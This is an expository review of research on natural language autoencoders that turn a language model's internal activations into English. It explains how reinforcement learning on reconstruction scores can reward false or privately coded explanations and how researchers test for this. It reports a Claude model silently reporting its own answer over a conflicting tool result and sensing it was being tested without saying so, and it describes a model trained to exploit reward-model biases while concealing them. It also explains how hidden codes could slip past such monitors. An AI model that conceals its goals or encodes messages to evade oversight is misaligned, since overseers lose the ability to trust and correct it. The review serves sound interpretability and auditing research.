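# Reinforcement learning on interpretability readouts: how a decoder can score as faithful without being faithful, and how to detect it

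## How activations are turned into text and scored

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are pairs of language models that describe the internal state of another language model, the target model, in ordinary English. The verbalizer takes a list of numbers from inside the target model and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor comes close. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes the method. The researchers work at Anthropic, which had already used NLAs to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

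The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal numbers represent. A readout is any human-readable output derived from those numbers. Many readouts need further work before a person can make much sense of them. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks an internal state into a few directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to inspect and name each direction. An NLA produces prose directly, and it learns without being given correct descriptions.

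Without correct descriptions to compare against, the reward can only measure whether the text carries information about the activations, and a text can carry that information even if its statements are false. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the source passage is about a historical dynasty, and the explanation names a king the passage never mentions.

### Origins

In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, the Consistency Lens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit in their acknowledgements. Meanwhile, other researchers used supervised learning to train models to read activations. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations, using conversations whose opening instruction determines the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and showed that training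 them on the general task of recovering the surrounding text improves their answers.

Supervised training limits these readers to cases where researchers already know from another source what an activation holds. Training on reconstruction removes that limit because the target is the activation itself. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), and reported that the early outputs were often plausible but very lossy, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

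### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, this vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token. Attention then brings in information from other positions, and each layer adds an update. Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in several of the experiments, an activation has 3,584 entries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes activations as numbers that encode Claude's thoughts.

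The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to write four or five snippets describing a vector. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, so the activation enters the network where a word normally would. The verbalizer then samples its explanation token by token, so the same activation yields a different text on each run.

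The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, truncated at the layer the activation came from. Its input is the explanation, a text of under 500 tokens, placed in a fixed prompt without the source passage. A learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

### Loss, reward and score

Write h for the activation, z for the explanation and AR(z) for the reconstructor's guess. Both halves train to reduce the average squared distance between activation and guess:

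L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations that the verbalizer samples for each. The reward for a single explanation is the same distance with a minus sign:

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one, so only its direction matters. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, which is why some later authors report cosines.

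A raw distance is hard to judge on its own, since a constant guess may already land fairly near. The usual score therefore compares the loss with the error of always guessing the mean activation h̄. It is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.75, the remaining error is a quarter of what the constant guess would leave. This does not mean that three quarters of the claims in the explanation are true, because FVE only compares vectors, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses a related score, a cosine rescaled so that 0 is the average match with the wrong activation, so his figures are not on the same scale as FVE figures.

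### How the pair trains

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from explanations. The verbalizer cannot learn this way, because its parameters affect the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation, and the reconstructor's error determines each explanation's reward. The update then makes explanations with above-average rewards for their group more probable and the rest less probable. An activation that is easy to reconstruct gives no advantage, because it benefits every explanation in the group equally.

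The loss scores each account of an activation separately, but the group-relative update compares accounts with one another. It compares them only by the distance between each reconstruction and the original activation, so a false account beats a true one if its reconstruction is closer. Denamganaï (2026) writes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that nothing in this training compares one account with another, which is true of the loss but not of the update.

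The actual recipe also takes the logarithm of the error before using it as the reward. This preserves the ranking of explanations within a group but changes the gaps between their rewards. In informal tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that dropping the logarithm slowed training but produced markedly better writing at the same FVE.

Each training step updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor on the same batch. The verbalizer's update uses the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, but between steps the reconstructor adapts to the text the verbalizer currently writes.

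The text stays legible partly because of a warm start, a round of supervised training on example descriptions before any reinforcement learning. Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense because they had never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where each snippet stops. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are a different model's guesses, based on the text and made without access to the activations. Their style, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persists through all later training.

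The second ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. As Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, and Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

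E[r(h, z)] − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

where β sets how much a departure from the original way of writing costs.

The target model stays frozen, so training changes only the decoder. If a developer uses a readout as a reward for the target model, training changes that model too, and its activations can shift to suit the readout.

### Why the score does not fix what the words mean

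Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the explanation to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

Suppose a rule g turns every possible text into another text, and no two texts end up the same. The rule might swap "north" and "south" everywhere, or turn each paragraph into a unique string of gibberish. If g is applied to a trained verbalizer's output, and the reconstructor undoes g before working as it did before, its guess for every activation stays the same, and so does the loss. Since g can be undone, the reverse also holds, so no such relabelling can raise or lower the best achievable loss.

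Lek and colleagues' analysis of the best possible reconstructor gives another way to see this. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes z. With activations and guesses of length one, the lowest expected loss for that text is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The text enters this expression only as a tag on a set of activations. What the tag means in English plays no part. (The formula has a second consequence: a text can rule out many candidate activations and earn nothing for it, if the average stays where it was.)

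Denamganaï connects the point to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver are rewarded for coordinating and a signal means only what the two have settled on. An NLA is such a pair, but its signals are English sentences, which already mean something to a human reader.

As an invented numerical example, suppose the activations come from court chronicles, each about one of 21 Korean kings. The theme of the passage (a trial, a battle, a succession) accounts for 80% of the variance in the activations, and the king's name accounts for the other 20%. Assume that the kings are equally common, equally far apart as vectors and unrelated to the theme, that scaling to length one can be ignored, and that the verbalizer always gets the theme right. The table shows the FVE for four ways of handling the name. The middle column uses the verbalizer's own reconstructor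 after full training, and the last uses an independent reconstructor that never saw this verbalizer's output and learned the names in their ordinary sense.

| What the explanation contains besides the theme | Own reconstructor | Independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A name picked at random | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The true name | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A consistently swapped name | 1.00 | 0.58 |

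With no name, the reconstructor's best guess is the average king, which loses the 20%. A random name carries no information, so the pair's own reconstructor learns to ignore it, and the score stays at 0.80 with no penalty for the false name. In the last row, the verbalizer consistently replaces each king's name with a fixed substitute, such as "Sejong" for Jungjong. Its reconstructor learns the substitutions and recovers everything, so this verbalizer gets the same training score as the truthful one, 1.00. The independent reconstructor decodes "Sejong" as Sejong, so its reconstruction is worse with the swapped name than with no name.

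Deleting the random name leaves the pair's score unchanged, while deleting the swapped name lowers it from 1.00 to 0.80. A claim is grounded if altering it makes the reconstruction worse, so both names are false, but only the swapped one is grounded. Both are confabulations, meaning claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. Dingeto calls a claim faithful only if it is both grounded and true of the activation. Of the four explanations, only the one with the true name contains a faithful claim about the king. He uses the term "private code" for wording like the swapped name, which only the co-trained reconstructor relies on, and he found such codes in small models trained on synthetic stories.

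A high fidelity score that comes from something other than a true description can be called illegitimate fidelity, though this is not an established term. The swapped name is a clear example. The random name is a less clear one, because the 0.80 score came from a true theme and the mistake is to credit any of it to the name.

### What favours the readable version

If the objective scores the truthful verbalizer and the swapped one equally, something else must explain why released NLAs write recognisable English that often fits the text. Possible explanations are the warm start, the KL penalty and the tendencies that both halves inherit as language models.

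The warm start matters because it gives the verbalizer and reconstructor a shared code that neither gains by changing alone. If the reconstructor already associates "Jungjong" with the right direction, a verbalizer that switches to "Sejong" loses reward until the reconstructor learns the new association. In early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers degenerate into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Plain English is also the easiest code to learn, because the reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers, which respond to a king's name in roughly the ordinary way before any training.

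The KL penalty does little to keep the verbalizer truthful about details that the warm start didn't teach it to read, including ones a reader would want to trust. In the invented-kings example, suppose the warm-started verbalizer gives the true king a probability of 0.90 and each of the other twenty 0.005. Always writing the true name then gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.90), or about 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Always writing a particular wrong name gives ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3 nats, which deters the swap unless β is tiny. Now suppose the warm start never taught the verbalizer to read the name, so all 21 kings are equally likely. The divergence is then ln 21, or about 3.0 nats, whether the name is true or false. The penalty protects the conventions that the warm start established. Where there was no convention, the first association that training produces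 may persist, and the true name has no initial advantage beyond whatever the reconstructor inherited.

### True of what?

So far, "true" has meant true of the source passage, but that is only one of the three things Denamganaï says a claim in an explanation can be about. The distinction determines what any given test can establish.

A claim can be about the input text, such as "the passage names King Jungjong", which can be checked against the transcript. A claim can also be about what the activation stores, such as "this vector encodes that the king is Jungjong". Under Denamganaï's definition, an activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced that activation. An activation may not settle a claim that is true of the text, because one vector at one layer need not retain every detail of a long passage. Finally, a claim can be about what the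 model's computation uses, such as "the model is about to complete the king's title, and is relying on the name to do it". A vector may encode the name even if no later layer uses it.

To count errors, researchers usually give a separate language model the passage and the explanation, and it splits the explanation into claims and checks each one against the passage. Lek and colleagues, who run such a check, say that it assesses support in the context, not how well the text describes internal computation. A verbalizer that guesses a detail from general knowledge therefore gets credit if the guess fits the passage, even if the activation didn't contain that detail. The check also marks a correct claim about the model's inference as unsupported if the passage never states that inference.

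The most direct way to test what an activation stores is to use a probe, a small and usually linear classifier trained to predict one property from the activation vector. Accurate predictions on new examples are good evidence that the vector contains the information in a form a simple classifier can use. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be stored in a nonlinear form.

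The reconstruction score also bears on what the activation stores, but less directly than its name suggests. The verbalizer receives information about the passage only through the activation, so if its text lets the reconstructor tell that activation from others, the text must carry information that the activation held. The text can still be false, as in the swapped kings example, where a false sentence conveyed the information perfectly. Flipping or deleting one claim at a time tests individual claims, but it still measures what the reconstructor depends on, which, as Dingeto stresses, is not the same as what the target model depends on.

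Testing whether the target model uses a state in its computation requires changing the state and observing what the model does. Šekrst and Geld's standard example comes from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A wrong account of the feature's role would probably have predicted an effect that didn't appear. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation "faithful" only if it gives a state the role it actually plays in producing the output. Dingeto explicitly leaves downstream computation out of his definition, so he and they could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an explanation is faithful.

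For oversight, the valuable claims are those that can be settled from the activation but not from the transcript, such as claims about what a model plans or suspects without writing it down. But the confabulation rates reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and by Lek and colleagues all concern claims about the input text, which can be checked against the passage itself.

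## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders: what reconstruction training improved

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more informative, though by a smaller margin. The quality of their writing fell, and false claims stayed about as common.

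### The training runs

The researchers cut off each warm-start snippet at a random point. One snippet describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off inside the word "Joseon". Claude Opus 4.5's list for this snippet includes the half-finished name of the dynasty, the formal chronicle style and the likelihood of quoted dialogue from a cabinet meeting. The researchers concede that asking Opus for a model's thoughts "deliberately leads the witness", and they expect this to introduce unknown biases into the explanations.

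The reinforcement learning that followed did not require summaries. About 95% of the training text resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft's Hugging Face model card for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, which reads layer 20, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the training set, an even mix of chat and web text.

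All three Claude NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model and were trained on the same text, but with different hyperparameters and budgets. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations described next. The target models differ too much to say why, but a higher FVE on one model doesn't guarantee better explanations than a lower FVE on another.

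### Five prediction tasks

Nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so the researchers built five tasks in which they could anticipate some of the content, and tested whether a grader could recover it from the explanation. In one task, the grader classifies the source text, and in another, it picks out the text's true continuation. Lek and colleagues report that the Claude NLAs had accuracies of about 78–86% on the first and 93–98% on the second.

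Performance on all five tasks improved over training for all three models, but some of the gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, which removes fewer than a fifth of its errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that gains may be small because the chosen activation lacks the relevant information, the evaluation is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. It also seems likely that the verbalizer had already learned most of what these tasks test during the warm start, and that much of the variance it captured later is unrelated to them.

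The researchers acknowledge that a language model given only the source text would probably do well on all of these tasks. The tasks can show that explanations improve within a training run, but not that an explanation gives an investigator any information that isn't in the transcript.

Another experiment tested whether NLA training teaches a general ability to read activations. The researchers took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four points in training and fine-tuned each on the LatentQA data to answer questions about activations. All of them beat a copy of Opus 4.6 that had no earlier practice with activations. But more reinforcement learning did not steadily help, and the checkpoint that had only the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Another kind of preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens preceding an activation, took less compute and often did as well. Rewording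 a question could shift scores by ten percentage points in either direction, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the later gains in FVE reflect a better general ability to read activations. The verbalizer may mostly be putting more of what it could already read into its text.

### Explanations that led to checkable facts

Better evidence comes from cases where the researchers could confirm part of an explanation by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered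 in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The early and persistent mentions suggested a fault in the training data, perhaps prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. The researchers searched for such data and found it. This is good evidence that the explanations had picked up a real internal state, although it confirms only the theme of the inferred language, not the individual sentences around it.

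In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it was relying on an answer it had worked out beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this, since the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive, the researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy.

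### Editing an explanation and steering with it

The reconstructor allows a more direct test. A researcher can change the words of an explanation, convert both versions into vectors, and steer the target model along the difference between the vectors.

Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had shown that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the second line. For the same prompt, Opus 4.6's explanations at the line break mention a rabbit again and again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and computed

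Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

They then added this direction to the activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were partly incoherent, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

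The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 almost always answers with an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed the explanations so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", averaged the resulting direction over five explanations, and added it at one token of the system prompt. The model still always answered with a number, but it gave odd numbers more often than it did with no added direction or with a random one.

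Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then be causally connected to the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The set-up is also fragile, because changing the reward size in the formula dramatically changes the rate of even answers, and the experiment appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

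These edits are evidence against a private code for the words involved. The researchers changed the words according to their ordinary English meaning, and the target model's behaviour changed to match. There would be no reason to expect that if "rabbit" or "rewarded" were an arbitrary label. But the researchers edited only words they already had reason to suspect were important. The same explanation of the couplet also contains a quoted line about a "white jacket" that was never in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show what purpose that line served.

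### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it is hardest to detect when the model doesn't mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and voiced no suspicion, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

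There is no record of what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they sampled 50 random tokens from the response and had a grader read the explanation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

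Anthropic first compared sixteen evaluations with ordinary use. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for conversations on claude.ai. The grader also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can respond to testing as a topic as well as to a suspicion of being tested.

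The second manipulation steered the model directly. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested, then added or subtracted this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question in exam format became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

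Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding the artificiality of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to these manipulations in the same way as a belief about being tested. The objection applies very well to the comparison with ordinary use and to the rewritten prompts, but less well to steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged. Steering has a different weakness, because it inserts a direction derived from statements about testing into the layer that the verbalizer reads. Any verbalizer that can recognise the topic of testing should therefore write about it more. Subtracting the direction also made the model itself express suspicion less often on three alignment evaluations, so the direction does affect what the model says. Together, the results show that the verbalizer can read a state related to testing that the model doesn't mention, but they don't settle whether that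 state is a belief.

The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA measure flagged. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long may explain some of the misses, but not all of them, because even the tokens next to the voiced suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. An explanation without any sign of awareness is therefore weak evidence that the model is unaware. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

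### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The right answer in the auditing experiment is known because researchers planted it. Marks and colleagues had trained a variant of Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores.

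An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the variant, succeeding if its report established that the variant knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the variant's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent provoked one of the odd behaviours, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that attributed the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

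The NLA's training text contained none of the synthetic documents, so the verbalizer did not learn about the Oxford paper there, but it started as a copy of the misaligned variant, whose weights already held that knowledge. It might therefore name the paper from knowledge in its weights when the activation contains only a hint of the subject. Differences between layers suggest that the activation matters too. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not bring up reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had likewise found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. An auditor can use the information whichever source it came from, but the source matters for the claim that an explanation describes the activation.

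The advantage was narrower than it appears from the success rates. NLAs helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search the pretraining text alone, they often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and an NLA added nothing. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rubric undervalued. That is reasonable, but the change favours tools that produce such evidence.

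Mentions of reward-model bias generally became more frequent as NLA training went on, with a spike around the midpoint that the researchers cannot explain. This trend links the audit result to reinforcement learning more directly than the success rates do, because it compares earlier and later versions of the same NLA, while the success rates compare agents with and without an NLA.

### What did not improve

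Writing quality declined steadily over training, which did not surprise the researchers, since clear writing earns no reward in itself. The rate of false claims about the source text was substantial at the start and stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues later repeated the training procedure on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose.

To see which claims fail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 extract and check the claims in each explanation. Haiku 4.5 makes some mistakes, so the results are approximate. Claims about the theme of a passage were correct more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly place the text in the Joseon dynasty and then cite the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's annals, which the passage never mentions.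 Most false claims were at least loosely related to the passage.

This pattern makes sense if themes account for more of an activation's direction than names and quotations do. Getting the theme wrong would then make the reconstruction much worse, while getting a source title wrong would change it little. The researchers also found strong agreement between explanations and sparse autoencoder features. But the features tend to be broad concepts and the explanations' claims are often more specific, so this agreement is also better evidence for the themes than for the details.

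The researchers compared the claims in the explanation of a text's final token with those in the explanations of the tokens just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading explanations for their themes, and giving more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several positions. A repeated claim can still be false, because a verbalizer with a consistent bias could make the same mistake at every token.

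### Deleting one claim at a time

If true claims make a reconstruction better, the reconstructor might be usable for checking whether claims are true. The researchers tested this by deleting single claims from explanations and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the passage also increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

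Both differences hold on average but are noisy within individual transcripts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Deleting a false claim may still raise the error if the claim points in roughly the right direction. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the reconstructor responds to proximity, since true claims are on average the closest, followed by related falsehoods.

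The result also bears on a puzzle that the researchers raise. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training might be expected to reduce the share of false claims, but it didn't. One possible answer is that an explanation can contain both, and reinforcement learning rewards removing a false claim only if the explanation scores better without it or with something more useful in its place. A false claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction error isn't penalized, and a related false claim increases the reward if deleting it would make the reconstruction worse.

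The researchers deleted only claims about the input text, so the result does not cover claims about what the model plans or suspects.

### Rewriting the explanation

An explanation could also carry information in a form that no reader would notice, such as the order of its points or the choice between two synonyms. Hiding information this way is called steganography. To look for it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations in several ways and passed the new versions to the reconstructor. If FVE depended on a hidden code that the rewriting destroyed, it should fall sharply.

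| Rewriting | Effect on FVE | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Small drop | The order of the points carries little information |
| Paraphrasing | Small drop | The exact wording carries little information |
| Translating into French | Small drop | English spelling and word choice carry little information |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | Large drop | Unclear, because a summary also removes content |
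| Rewriting for coherence | Large drop | Unclear, because this removes contradictory claims |

The gap for the first three did not widen over training, so the researchers found little evidence of steganography. They regard the large drops for the other two rewrites as expected, since both remove information. That is fair, but the coherence rewrite removes contradictions, and contradictory claims cannot both be true, so some of the lost score may have come from false statements. The gap for these two rewrites may have grown late in training. That could happen without any hidden code, because an explanation that offers several incompatible guesses at a name could help the reconstructor more than one that offers none.

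The rewriting tests also cannot detect a code that uses the meaning of the words. In the invented example of the kings, a good paraphrase or French translation would keep the swapped names, so the reconstructor would decode them as before and FVE would barely change. Dingeto looks for such codes by altering individual claims and by using an independent reconstructor.

### More optimisation pressure

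Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that, with enough optimisation pressure, the reinforcement learning would likely degenerate into steganography, though so far only early runs without a warm start have produced garbled text. They also list as a limitation that the text might be "only seemingly interpretable", which would be harder to notice than gibberish.

The second failure they name is that the verbalizer could copy out the source passage instead of describing the activation. Some explanations already quote sentences from the passage word for word. The training contexts are longer than an explanation can be, so the verbalizer can't copy long passages in full, but stronger training could make it copy more.

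A hidden convention can form more easily because the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start from the target model and inherit its associations between words and ideas, including some that a human reader would never think of. For example, an unnecessary adjective in the second sentence of an explanation could come to signal a hostile intention. The reconstructor might learn this signal with very little training, which would raise the score, while the sentence would look harmless to a human reader.

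The small losses under paraphrase and translation are evidence that such a convention was not a major source of the score in the NLAs Anthropic tested. They are weaker evidence against a rare signal, because FVE is an average over many activations and would hardly change if a code appeared in only a few of them. A paraphrasing model that shares the same associations may also preserve the signal. Passing every explanation through several unrelated paraphrasing models during training would make codes based on style much harder to learn, but it would not remove a consistently false name.

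## A verbalizer first taught false descriptions

If the reward does not favour true text, whether an NLA's explanations are true should depend heavily on what the warm start taught the verbalizer. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (July 2026). They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the warm-start descriptions written by Claude. When Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions, reinforcement learning still raised the reconstruction score almost to its usual level, and the explanations stayed false.

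Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code and its settings for this model, except that they trained on 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. Claude described each snippet in two or three short paragraphs, the last of which had to cover the very end of the snippet. The verbalizer could write at most 150 tokens. The control run, which used ordinary descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic had reached 0.75, and Zhang and Turner attribute the difference to their smaller dataset.

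### Planted sentences about Carthage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had conceded that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases, so Zhang and Turner deliberately added a known one. They ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". They chose an opinion that Qwen was very unlikely to hold so that critics couldn't argue that the model really held it. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations. Within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence had disappeared completely.

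The sentence is the same for every activation, so it gives the reconstructor no information. That alone would not lead training to remove it, because the reward doesn't penalize length. But explanations are limited to 150 tokens, and the sentence takes up roughly a dozen. Using those tokens for something that varies with the activation allows a closer reconstruction and so a higher reward. The sentence's position may also have made it easier to lose, since a verbalizer that writes a little more about the passage reaches the limit before it mentions Carthage.

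The KL penalty did not preserve the sentence. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer omitted it once in a hundred explanations. Always omitting it would then incur a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is close to the 5.3 nats that deterred swapping a name in the invented example of the kings. Unlike swapping a name, however, dropping a useless sentence brings a gain in reconstruction to offset the penalty.

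In the second experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to work a love of Carthage into every part of its descriptions. A bias spread through the whole text should be harder to remove. For a snippet that breaks off after "21 of the", Claude compared the unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those was about Carthage College. Claude had fitted its comparisons to the passages, so they carried some information, but plain wording conveys the same information in fewer tokens.

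This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does more than preserve habits from the warm start. But both planted biases used up tokens, so removing them freed space under the token limit. Removing a bias that replaces one word with another of the same length, such as a wrong name for the right one, frees no space. A planted sentence that survives training would therefore be a bad sign, but its disappearance is little evidence that the remaining text is true.

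The limit also leaves in text that the reconstructor doesn't need. In an experiment on another small model, Qwen3-8B, adding a small per-token penalty to the reward shortened explanations by 28% and left FVE almost unchanged. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, and some may have come from dropping content that had contributed nothing to the score.

### False descriptions

In the third experiment, Claude had to identify the features that matter most for predicting the next words, then write related statements that were entirely false. For a snippet advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

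Claude almost always quoted the text's ending correctly, even though its instructions told it to describe the ending falsely, and it sometimes also got the kind of document right. For example, the advertisement breaks off at the word "wheat", and the description quotes that word correctly before adding an invented digression about Japanese pottery.

After supervised training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 with the false descriptions, compared with 0.61 with the ordinary ones. Both figures appear to be for descriptions that Claude wrote with access to the passage. That would explain why 0.61 is so far above the 0.3–0.4 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report after the warm start, when the reconstructor has to work from the verbalizer's text. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the difference, with the NLA first trained on false descriptions finishing at 0.68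 and the control at 0.70.

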